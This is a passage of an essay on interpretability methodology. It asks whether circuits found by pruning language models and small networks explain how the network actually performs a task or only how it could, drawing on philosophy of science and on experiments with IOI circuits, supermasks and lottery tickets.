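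These experiments show that the sparse model's channels correspond to something the dense model uses. This is a real finding because the researchers picked the channels by studying the sparse circuit, and the changes had the predicted effect in another network. But any model that closes strings correctly must carry the type of quotation mark forward somehow. In both experiments, the researchers also intervened just before the model's last attention or MLP layer, after most of the computation was done, so the results provide little evidence about how the dense model worked out the quote type, or whether it finds the opening mark with one signal and copies its type with another, as the sparse circuit does. To test that, researchers could change each signal separately and check whether the dense model makes the errors the circuit predicts.

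### Explaining a pattern and explaining one network

Batterman separates two questions about rainbows. The first is why a particular rainbow has the bands it has, and the answer may depend on the sizes and shapes of the drops in that shower. The second is why all rainbows have the same pattern although showers differ, and even a complete description of every shower might not answer it.

A minimal model explains why a pattern appears across many networks. The theorem about random frequencies, for example, helps explain why so many different networks can learn modular addition. It doesn't show which frequencies a given network uses, or whether that network has also memorized a wrong answer to one of the 3,481 possible sums when $n = 59$. Details that are irrelevant to one behavior can matter a great deal to another, just as a liquid's chemistry doesn't affect the shape of its flow through a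 pipe but does determine whether it is safe to drink.

People who deploy a network usually have questions about that particular network. A minimal model can help them only if their network belongs to the class that the model represents. Physicists can often tell which class a magnet belongs to from its dimensions and symmetry, without studying its atoms. Nobody knows which features would identify a language model's class, so researchers would have to look inside the deployed network.

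## The view that a circuit shows only how the network could do the task

Researchers can learn how a deployed network works by looking inside it only if they can recognize the mechanism when they find it. Skeptics doubt that pruning lets them do this. A search returns one circuit that passes the tests, but if many others would also pass, the result doesn't show which of them the network uses, if any. If 20 circuits pass and at most one is the mechanism, a researcher who has found one of the 20 and has no other evidence has at most a 5% chance of having found the right one.

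### What a how-possibly explanation establishes

According to *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (Verreault-Julien, 2018), a how-possibly explanation establishes that something is a possible explanation, while a how-actually explanation establishes that it is the actual one. A model is evidence for one claim or the other. On this account, a pruned subnetwork with a high sufficiency score is strong evidence that the circuit is a possible explanation of how the network does the task, but weak evidence that it is the actual one. Learning more about the full network can change the circuit's status, even if the circuit stays the same.

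A circuit may show only how the network could do the task even if, as a mechanist might answer, it differs from most models in science by accurately describing real parts. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, argues that a model can accurately represent both a phenomenon and its proposed cause and still only possibly explain it. For example, in a house with two staircases, an accurate drawing of the back stairs shows how a guest could have reached the second floor, but she may have taken the front stairs.

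Some circuits don't even show how a network could do the task. *How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes demonstrating that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. A mask with a thousand edges that nobody has interpreted only demonstrates that a network could do the task. The string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found explains how a network could close strings, because a reader can follow each step. It is a further question whether the circuit also explains how their network closes them.

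### Missing evidence for the link

A how-possibly explanation lacks evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon scientists want to understand. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, calls the extent of this lack "link uncertainty".

Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which he ran with two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbors are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves, the board is segregated, even though no coin moves just because it is in the minority. The model showed that mild individual preferences could segregate a neighborhood without any institutional racism, but not that they had done so anywhere. Two decades later, W. A. V. Clark tested the idea on real populations and found limited evidence that preferences do contribute, so the same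 model could now help explain actual segregation.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the link is well supported. Another predicts diseases from medical records, but it seems partly to track doctors' decisions to order tests, so it explains less about why people fall ill. The third predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its makers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, even though it picked up grooming habits and conventions for profile pictures. Sullivan concludes that missing evidence for the link limits what people can understand from these networks more than ignorance of their inner workings does.

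Two other philosophers of science have replied that these problems can't be separated. Schelling's rules are short and fixed, so people can reason about what the model will do, whereas training gives a neural network rules that nobody chose or can easily state. If nobody knows which features a network relies on, it may be succeeding through a misleading correlation, and checking for this means learning how the network works. The philosophers accept that an opaque network can suggest hypotheses or reveal correlations, but deny that it can provide explanatory understanding, which requires something close to a correct explanation.

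Neither side was writing about circuits, but their arguments can be applied to them. In their examples, the network is a model of something in the world, whereas in pruning, the circuit is a model of the full network. Sullivan's argument implies that studying a circuit, however closely, won't show that the network uses it. The reply implies that researchers can't properly test the link between a circuit and the full network if nobody understands the circuit, because they could only check whether the two produce the same outputs. Both points seem right here. Gao and colleagues could look for errors on long nested lists only because they knew that their bracket circuit computed an average.

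A circuit is also much more closely connected to the network than Schelling's coins were to the residents of a city, because its parts are parts of the network. It is still uncertain whether those parts do the same thing when the rest of the network is switched on.

### Checking every circuit in a tiny network

The skeptic's premise that many circuits pass the tests is an empirical claim. Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, but in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every circuit in networks with a handful of neurons. They call an explanation "identifiable" if it is the only one that passes the tests. The term comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Two explanations of the same behavior conflict if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm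 in different parts of the network.

Méloux and colleagues began with XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program can compute this in more than one way. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and output 1 if either is true. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and asked which logical steps it used and where.

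They searched in two directions. The first, "where-then-what", starts with the circuit. They ran each possible circuit as a separate network, with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept those that got every answer right. They then tried to label every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fit its activations and the labels of the neurons feeding into it. They found 85 such circuits and 45,543 labelings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

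The second direction, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the two still gave the same answer. They tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match them to the network.

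As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first direction and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one labeled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

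These totals overstate how many rival mechanisms there are. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If activations above 0.3 count as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, but if the cutoff is 0.7, it is an AND gate. A mechanist can say that the neuron does one piece of arithmetic and that the two labels come from rounding the result differently. Many of the 85 circuits must also share connections. Each needs at least one of the three connections into the output neuron, so at most three circuits could be completely separate from one another. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because both passed a test that intervenes on the network itself.

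Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. One option they consider is to ask only whether an explanation helps people predict or control the network. Another is to keep the uniqueness requirement and choose the smallest circuit, but they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments choosing by size didn't leave just one. They are more hopeful about stricter rules that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. An explanation could also be required to pass many different kinds of test. They also allow that uniqueness may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

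### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

A language model is so much larger than these networks that two of its circuits for the same task could be almost entirely separate. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such pairs to challenge the assumption that each ability of a language model has a single, or nearly single, mechanism. They call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis.

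The experiments used zero ablation, so every circuit had to work on its own, without the information that interchange ablation can leave in the deleted parts. Researchers in this area call a circuit a "sheaf" if it contributes to the behavior and also works alone.

After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The search minimizes

$$L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \frac{\lambda_o}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

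The first term rewards doing the task, the second rewards a small circuit, and the third rewards choosing edges without which the rest of the network can't do the task. In the last term, $R$ is the set of edges already found, $|E|$ is the number of edges in the whole network, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the search currently favors keeping edge $e$. The penalty rises as the search favors more edges from $R$.

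On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, this produced circuit A, with 1,158 edges, and circuit B, with 1,289. Each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance. The network has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, roughly half as many.

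The method worked on eight other sets of test prompts, which covered grammar and Python documentation. The overlap in edges ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and no circuit's accuracy fell below 91%. But circuits A and B each include around 70% of the network's nodes, and their overlap in nodes is 64%, so they differ mostly in how they connect the same heads and MLPs.

Chen and colleagues then ran the IOI search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, only 11 of which appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the searches weren't converging on a common core. Yet if each run had picked 3% of the edges at random, the chance of even one edge appearing in all 20 circuits would be practically zero. Those 11 edges also scored over 90% on their own, so the circuits do share a tiny core that does most of the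 task.

They distinguish their alternative circuits from the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, which do little until someone ablates the main heads. They argue that these circuits are all active while the network runs normally. They have less evidence for this than for their other claims, because each circuit passed its test with the rest of the network set to zero. Nearly every edge in a running network carries some signal, but that doesn't show that the network uses that signal to do the task.

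### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues searched within the 11 common edges and found a three-edge circuit that got 86.7% of the IOI sentences right. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of one attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output.

Wang and colleagues had already studied this head. It lowers the logit of whatever name it attends to, and in the full network it works against the right answer. That suggests how the three-edge circuit works. Because the inputs to its queries and keys are replaced with zeros, the head attends to all tokens equally. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it therefore attends to "John" twice and "Mary" once, and presumably lowers John's logit more. If so, the circuit is a clear example of a how-possibly explanation, because it solves the task by counting names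 with a head that hinders the task in the intact network.

Chen and colleagues used this circuit to test whether any edges are indispensable. At first, these three edges seemed to be. Removing them from the circuits found earlier cut average accuracy to 52.3%, about chance, and searches that excluded them found no circuit that scored above 80%. But when the researchers split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, they found small, accurate circuits for each group that used none of the three edges. When they removed any one of the three from the full network, it still got at least 99.8% right, but when they removed any two, it got less than 32% right.

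They conclude that no edge is essential. The split doesn't support this very well, because it makes the task easier. If the sentence always has the form "Mary and John ... John gave a drink to", the answer is always the first name, and a circuit can get it right without detecting that a name occurs twice. On the mixed sentences, where a circuit must detect the repeated name, no search succeeded without the three edges.

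The removal experiment is also hard to interpret. The three edges form a single chain, so removing any one of them breaks it. The first removal barely affects the full network's performance, so the network doesn't need the chain. The damage from a second removal must come from breaking other paths that run through the same edges, such as the many that begin at the first MLP.

### A theorem about low-overlap circuits

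Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose that keeping an edge changes each of the network's logits by some amount, and that these changes simply add up. For a given logit and input $x$, let $T_1(x)$ be the total change from one set of edges and $T_2(x)$ the total from another. The two sets have nearly the same effect if

$$|T_1(x) - T_2(x)| \le \delta$$

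for every logit and every input, where $\delta$ is a small number. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap between the full network's top logit and the runner-up. The theorem states that if two sets with little overlap meet this condition, and pruning moves every logit by less than $\gamma/2$, then both circuits give the same answers as the full network. The last step is easy to see. The top logit falls by less than half the gap and the runner-up rises by less than half, so they can't change places.

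The theorem assumes that two such sets exist. A separate counting argument is meant to make this likely, on the grounds that possible circuits so outnumber distinguishable outputs that some circuits must have matching effects. But the proof uses a coarse graph with one edge for each head and MLP, which for GPT-2 small means 12 × 13 = 156 edges and $2^{156}$ circuits. If the test results consist of $D$ numbers, the argument has to allow for at least $2^D$ outcomes. It therefore guarantees nothing for a test of 156 or more sentences, even with one number recorded for each. The finer graph in the experiments has vastly more circuits, so coincidences are more plausible there.

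The assumption that effects add up is also doubtful for circuits like A and B. It is reasonable for small changes to a network, but replacing 96% of the edges with zero is drastic. The case for many circuits therefore depends on the experiments.

### When either of two causes is enough

Two circuits that each do the task can be understood as a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has two or more causes and each is enough by itself. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one rock at a time would find that neither made a difference.

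This can happen in a network when a neuron's response levels off. Suppose two neurons, each with activation 0 or 1, feed into a third whose activation is

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6a_1 + 6a_2 - 3)}}$$

$b$ is about 0.05 with both inputs off, 0.95 with one on, and 0.9999 with both on. Ablating either input when both are on changes $b$ by less than 0.05, so a search that tests one neuron at a time would probably discard both inputs. To avoid this, Mueller suggests ablating parts in combination and switching parts on when they would normally be off.

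Backup heads are a different case, which philosophers call preemption. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Removing either throw alone wouldn't save the bottle, but only Suzy's rock actually broke it. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. When several parts of a network push toward the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a visible difference.

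Another of Chen and colleagues' measurements counts against treating circuits A and B as the missing example. They separately removed each circuit's edges from the full network and kept everything else. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, so if B were a backup, the network should still have done the task. Instead, its accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Removing B lowered it to 45.8%.

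Perhaps both circuits depend on some of the 96 edges they share. The search rewarded finding edges that the network can't do without, so both circuits were likely to include any such edges. Alternatively, zeroing A's edges may disturb the network so much that B stops working. In that case, B can do the task when the rest of the network is inactive, but not when the rest is active and damaged. Whatever the reason, A and B aren't two independent mechanisms that can each take over from the other.

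### How a mechanist can reply

A mechanist can accept that a network contains several mechanisms for one task. A person has two kidneys and can live with either one, but a description of the left kidney is still a true description of part of how she filters her blood, not just a how-possibly explanation. The skeptic arrived at the 5% figure by assuming that at most one of the 20 circuits was real. If all 20 are real, finding any of them is a success. Chen and colleagues are fairly close to this position, since they think the circuits researchers find are meaningful and causally relevant, and object only to calling any one of them *the* mechanism.

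The kidney comparison fails for A and B because the network can't do without either. A better version of the reply is that the network performs one large, distributed computation, and each circuit is a sample of it big enough to work. Chen and colleagues also favor a distributed picture. But this view concedes much to the skeptic, because it implies that no small circuit is the whole mechanism, and that a circuit's parts may matter only in combination with parts the search deleted.

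Mechanists can also argue that perhaps only one circuit matches the network's computation and the others pass because the tests are too easy. This is plausible, since masks can get above-chance results even from random weights. Chen and colleagues' comparison of search methods gives it some support. They ran the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, which uses interchange ablation, several times on IOI. When they scored circuits only on the task, the least similar pair had an overlap of 6%. When they applied a stricter requirement, that circuits match the full network's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 34%.

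Chen and colleagues, however, think the higher figure makes the method look more stable than it is, because the stricter score makes the search keep edges that matter to other features of the output and not to the task. That may be true of some edges. But a circuit that ignores those features could get the right name in a way the network doesn't. The stricter score helps to rule this out, though 34% is still far from a unique answer.

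The type of ablation also affects how much the circuits vary. Chen and colleagues used another method, which deletes edges one by one, and varied the order in which it examined the heads. With interchange ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every circuit. With zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges, of which only 302 did. Some of the variation among circuits therefore comes from the artificial conditions of the test. Zero ablation can't explain all of it, since the 6% overlap occurred under interchange ablation.

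A third reply appeals to abstraction, which Bokulich (2014) argues in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* that philosophers have neglected when separating how-possibly from how-actually explanations. Two circuits with different edges may carry out the same algorithm, in which case the choice between them does not matter. At a high enough level, even the three-edge circuit matches the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues described, because both work against the repeated name, though they differ in how they do it. A mechanist who makes only the abstract claim is less likely to be wrong, but gives up the list of parts that made circuits attractive.

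### Evidence that would decide between them

Researchers could settle much of this with experiments on the full network. They could first repeat the removal test on A and B, but leave the 96 common edges intact and replace the values on the removed edges with values from other prompts instead of zeros. If the network contains two independent mechanisms, it should still do the task without either circuit's remaining edges but fail without both. If it uses only A, only removing A should hurt performance. If both circuits are samples of one large computation, removing either should partly reduce performance.

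If the network can still do the task after A is ablated, that doesn't show it was using B before, since B might be a backup that would contribute little until A was removed. To check, researchers could record what B's edges carry when nothing is ablated and compare it with what they carry when B runs alone.

The other approach is to find sentences for which the candidates give different outputs and see which one matches the full network. An existing result may already settle this for the three-edge circuit. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 small still ranked the right name higher 77% of the time. A circuit that only counts names could not have told the two apart, and should have scored about 50%.

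## What keeping the weights frozen guarantees

The three-edge circuit for IOI seems to find the answer by counting names, which is probably not how GPT-2 small does it. Chen and colleagues changed none of the model's weights, so the circuit fully meets the frozen-weights condition. Freezing the weights therefore rules out some errors, but it doesn't guarantee that a circuit is the network's mechanism.

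### What the condition secures

Every kept weight exists in the original network, so a circuit that can do a task didn't get the ability from retraining.

Each part of the circuit also has a specific location in the full network, such as "the seventh head in layer 10", so researchers can study it while the rest of the network is running. They can record its activations on new text, patch it or delete it. The three-edge circuit, for example, looks suspicious mainly because Wang and colleagues had already studied its one attention head in the full network, where it works against the right answer.

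The guarantee covers weights but not activations, and it places no limit on how the search chooses the mask.

### Choosing a mask is a form of learning

Like ordinary training, a mask search lowers the loss on some data, usually by gradient descent, but it adjusts a mask of zeros and ones instead of the weights. The mask therefore depends on that data and can carry information about the task that was not in the original network.

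The number of possible masks limits how much information this can be. Suppose a network has 10,000 nodes and the search keeps 30 of them. The number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to specify which 30 is

$$\log_2 \binom{10{,}000}{30} \approx 291$$

By the same calculation, choosing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit from GPT-2 small's 144 takes about 95 bits. Choosing the 1,158 edges of Chen and colleagues' circuit A from about 32,500 takes about 7,200 bits. These figures are upper limits, and a search may use far fewer bits.

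A mask with only a few bits can pick out a subnetwork that does a task well if the network already has most of what the task needs. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) searched BERT, a language model, for subnetworks that could do tasks such as labeling parts of speech (*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*). Their coarsest masks had one bit for each of BERT's 72 large weight matrices, so the search could only keep or delete whole matrices. With those 72 bits, the subnetworks still did well at labeling parts of speech and at dependency parsing, which is identifying the word that each other word in a sentence depends on. The accuracy of the usual alternative, a small extra network trained on BERT's output, had already dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits.

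Cao and colleagues count this in favor of masks, since 72 bits are too few to hold much grammar and most of the knowledge must come from elsewhere. That inference is fair, but BERT isn't the only other source. They also trained a final layer that turns BERT's output into labels, and the 72 bits don't include it.

Good performance on new sentences shows that the mask hasn't simply stored the answers to the sentences used in the search, but not whether the circuit's ability came from the network or from the choice of mask. A search can also pick up a general rule, and a circuit that follows the rule will do well on new sentences wherever the rule came from.

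### Masks on untrained networks

Applying a mask to an untrained network shows most clearly what a mask can contribute. Researchers first did this while studying Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's "lottery ticket hypothesis." Frankle and Carbin had trained a network, deleted the weights that ended up small, reset the remaining weights to their random starting values, and trained again. The smaller network often learned as well as the full one, but only from those starting values.

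In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) left out the second round of training. A random network classifies about 10% of the MNIST images of handwritten digits correctly, which is chance. When they deleted the weights that end up small after training and left the others at their random starting values, accuracy rose to nearly 40%. When they kept only the weights that end up large and have the same sign before and after training, it reached 80%.

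"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" calls a mask that makes an untrained network perform better than chance a "supermask". It explains the improvement by saying that "masking is training". Training would have pushed many of the deleted weights toward zero, so deleting them moves the network in the same direction.

They then searched for supermasks by gradient descent, with every weight frozen at its random value. Accuracy reached 95.3% on MNIST, and 97.8% when they also rescaled the weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones. The same network with trained weights got 97.7%.

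Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to much larger networks. Their method gives each weight a score and keeps the weights with the highest scores in each layer. After each batch of images, it updates the score $s_{uv}$ of the weight $w_{uv}$ from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$:

$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv}$$

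Here $Z_u$ is the output of $u$, $I_v$ is the total input to $v$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The derivative measures how the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if $v$'s input rose. A weight's score therefore rises when its contribution would move $v$'s input in the direction that lowers the loss. The weight itself never changes, and a deleted weight can return if its score rises far enough.

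Keeping 30% of the weights in a random Wide ResNet-50 left a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights. It correctly classified 73.3% of the images in ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. That matched ResNet-34, a standard network with 21.8 million trained weights. The random weights in each layer had the same size and differed only in sign. Accuracy was 68.0% when the weights varied in size and were drawn from a normal distribution.

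The random network can't recognize dogs, so this subnetwork can't be its mechanism for recognizing them. The ability came from the mask, which takes about 61 million bits to specify. A circuit can therefore score highly with frozen weights even when the search has, in effect, built it.

### Why a random network contains good subnetworks

Ramanujan and colleagues give a simple reason to expect such subnetworks. Let $q$ be the tiny probability that one subnetwork of a random network happens to have weights close enough to those of a good network. If there are $S$ subnetworks, the chance that none is close enough is effectively

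$$(1-q)^S$$

As the network gets wider, the number of subnetworks grows so fast that this chance approaches zero. The argument assumes that subnetworks are independent, but they aren't, because they share weights. It also doesn't establish how wide the network must be.

Eran Malach and colleagues proved a more exact result in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). For any target network whose weights aren't too large, a big enough random network contains, with high probability, an untrained subnetwork that is about as accurate as the target.

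In a simplified version of the proof, the target multiplies an input $x$ by a weight $w$, and the random network must approximate this weight with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The random network has two layers for each layer of the target, so $x$ can reach its destination through many intermediate neurons. The path through neuron $i$ multiplies $x$ by a random number $a_i$. (Neurons that block negative signals need separate paths for positive and negative inputs.) Pruning removes every path except one for which $a_i$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $w$. Doing this for every weight approximately copies the whole network, provided the small errors don't grow too much from layer to layer. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (2020) restates an early version of this argument in terms of sampling whole random neurons until one behaves like the target neuron, then pruning the rest.

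The drawback is that a lucky path is rare. If the multipliers are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the error must be at most 0.001, only about one path in 1,000 will do. The first version of the theorem needed a random network whose width was roughly

$$\frac{d^5\, l^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for a target of width $d$ and depth $l$, according to *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020). For a target 100 neurons wide and 5 layers deep, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ neurons in each layer, before any constants.

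*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* gets the number down by keeping several paths for each weight instead of one. The effects of the paths add up, so the task is to find a set $K$ of paths for which

$$\sum_{i \in K} a_i \approx w$$

This is the subset-sum problem, which has far more candidate solutions, since 10 paths give 1,024 possible sums and 20 give more than a million. The number of paths needed for each weight then grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$, so the random network only has to be twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the target's size.

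The theorem should worry interpretability researchers less than it sometimes does. It concerns masks that delete individual weights from a random network that has many spare paths and is always larger than the network it imitates. It doesn't imply that 30 nodes in an arbitrary network can do an arbitrary task. A search that can only keep or delete whole attention heads has much less freedom to construct a new computation, so a small circuit of large components is less likely than a mask over millions of weights to be something the search created.

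### Controls with untrained networks

Researchers can measure how much the search contributes to a mask's score by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the mask found there scores as well, the original mask's score is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

Cao and colleagues reset either all of BERT's weights to random values or all except the word embeddings, which are the learned lists of numbers that represent individual words. The table gives the subnetworks' scores out of 100.

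| Task | Trained BERT | Reset except for word embeddings | Fully reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names of people, places and organizations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The highest score in the table is the least informative about what BERT learned. A subnetwork of trained BERT labels parts of speech with 93.4% accuracy, but a subnetwork with random weights above the word embeddings reaches 87.5%, so training the layers above the embeddings adds only about six points. The small gap makes sense because a word alone usually determines its part of speech. On dependency parsing, the gap is almost 33 points, which is good evidence that BERT learned something about grammar that the mask couldn't supply.

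In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) found that an untrained network could pass one of their two tests but not the other. They trained image classifiers to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In one task, the three matching pictures each showed a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it. To find out whether the network had separate subnetworks for "inside" and "touching", they searched for a mask that detected one and ignored the other. If the network keeps them separate, deleting the "inside" subnetwork should harm its ability to judge "inside" but leave its ability to judge "touching" mostly intact. They ran similar experiments on grammar with a small version of BERT.

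When the researchers repeated the search on random networks, they still found subnetworks that computed one rule and ignored the other. But in the random image classifiers, deleting the subnetwork left accuracy at chance on every task. In the random language models, the remaining network often did *better* on the rule whose subnetwork they had deleted. Only trained networks lost one ability and kept the other, and not all of them did. Three sets of results from trained networks, including the set for a rule about the number of shapes, didn't differ significantly from those of random networks.

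Deleting the subnetwork is the more informative test here because an untrained network has no pair of abilities to separate. A search can assemble a working subnetwork from random weights, but it has little influence over what the rest of the network can do. For the same reason, the usual necessity test is limited. It shows only that performance collapses without the subnetwork, which is weaker evidence than showing that one ability collapses and a closely related one survives.

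Recent studies don't consistently test an untrained network as a control. Wei and colleagues (2026) tested random weights and got above-chance results. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) used random edges and random masks as controls, but no untrained network. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared learned circuits with random circuits of the same size. The random circuits agreed with the full model on at most 67.9% of images, while the learned ones agreed on about 90%.

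Using a random circuit in a trained network as a baseline shows that the choice of parts matters. That choice would matter just as much if the search were building a solution instead of finding one already in the network, so this baseline can't replace a learned mask on an untrained network.

### A wrong circuit made of the right weights

A network can also mislead a search when all of its weights are trained and the mask is tiny. Suppose three nodes feed into an output that adds them up. One node carries a signal $A$, another carries $B$, and the last carries $-B$. The $B$ and $-B$ nodes always cancel, so the network computes

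$$A + B - B = A$$

Now suppose that $A$ and $B$ are always equal on the task data, and that each is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ the other half. For example, $A$ might be the type of quotation mark that opened the current string and $B$ the type that appears most often in the file. If every file in the task contains just one string, the two never differ. Since every node averages zero on this data, zero ablation and mean ablation give the same results:

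| Nodes kept | Output when $A=+1$, $B=+1$ | Output when $A=+1$, $B=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| All three (the full network) | +1 | +1 |
| $A$ only | +1 | +1 |
| $B$ only | +1 | −1 |
| $A$ and $-B$ | 0 | +2 |
| $B$ and $-B$ | 0 | 0 |

The $B$ node is the wrong explanation of the network, even though it is sufficient and necessary for the task and keeps its original weight. It does the task perfectly alone, and deleting only that node leaves $A - B$, which is always 0 on the task data, so the network can no longer answer. But when $A$ is $+1$ and $B$ is $-1$, the circuit answers $-1$ and the network answers $+1$. A search that keeps one node could still choose $B$, because $A$ does no better on the task.

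Restoring deleted nodes helps to expose harmful idealizations, but it doesn't solve this problem. If a researcher restores the $-B$ node beside the $B$ node, the output becomes 0, which seems to show that the circuit is wrong. But restoring $-B$ beside the $A$ node also gives 0 on the task data, so the accurate circuit fails the check too. Patching doesn't distinguish the two circuits either. Suppose both signals are $+1$ and the researcher gives the $B$ node its value from an input where both are $-1$. The output changes from $+1$ to $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, just as it does when the researcher patches the $A$ node instead.

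All these experiments change one of the $B$ nodes without the other. But in the network, anything that changes $B$ also changes $-B$, and the output stays the same. Only inputs on which $A$ and $B$ differ, or an intervention on the source of both $B$ nodes, will show which signal determines the output.

The example is artificial, since few networks have two nodes that cancel exactly. But partial cancellation does occur, and it is enough to cause a milder version of the problem. In GPT-2 small, some heads lower the logit of the correct name on the IOI task while others raise it.

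### How adjustment returns after the weights are frozen

Frozen weights also don't guarantee that the circuit contains no new numbers. Mean ablation adds some automatically. When a researcher runs a mean-ablated circuit, part $i$ receives

$$\sum_{j\ \text{kept}} y_j(x) \;+\; \sum_{j\ \text{deleted}} \bar{y}_j$$

The second sum is the same for every input, so it works like a bias, a constant that networks normally learn in training. If the averages come from general text, this constant can shift the circuit's activations in a direction that never occurs in the network on the task. Suppose a node outputs 0 on every task input but averages 2 across all text. Deleting it adds 2 to everything downstream. The search can therefore improve the circuit's results by deleting nodes whose averages happen to favor the right answers.

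Researchers sometimes also adjust the circuit afterwards. Gao and colleagues, for example, refitted the output logits and rescaled nodes in the bracket circuit by hand. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, in which a network stores several concepts in overlapping sets of neurons.

These changes are probably small for the string-closing circuit, but results from untrained networks show that a small change of scale can matter a lot. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the weights in each layer by a single number, the layer's total number of weights divided by the number kept. This raised one masked network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, from 65.3% to 76.3%, compared with 78.3% for a trained network. Layer normalization, a standard step in transformers that rescales activations, can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

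A paper that reports frozen weights should therefore also report every other fitted value and how the circuit performs without it. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much of the score comes from the network.

### Changing the weights to get a smaller circuit

Senthil Kumar deliberately let the weights change. Circuits found in ordinary networks often have hundreds of edges, too many for a person to check, so Circuit Condensation trains the network until a smaller circuit is enough.

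In each round, the procedure ranks the remaining edges by importance and cuts the weakest, 30% at first, replacing their signals with those from a partner prompt. It then trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modify the original ones, until the circuit's output probabilities are again close to the original model's. If task accuracy has fallen by more than five percentage points, or the model has become more than 5% worse at predicting other text, the procedure undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

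The adapter learns to match the original model's probabilities rather than the correct answers. Training it on the correct answers could let it relearn the task through whatever path remained after pruning. Matching probabilities makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The study tested 32 combinations of task and model, covering IOI and three other tasks in eight models. The condensed circuits were smaller than those from the best frozen-weights method in 30 of the 32, by a factor of 8.1 on average. To check that the new weights were responsible, Senthil Kumar ran the same search without training the adapter. The resulting circuits were larger in 29 of the 32, by a factor of 7.4 on average.

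Testing every subset of a circuit's edges is practical only for small circuits, because a circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets and one with 400 edges has $2^{400}$. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 small circuits and found that 11 contained no smaller circuit that did the task.

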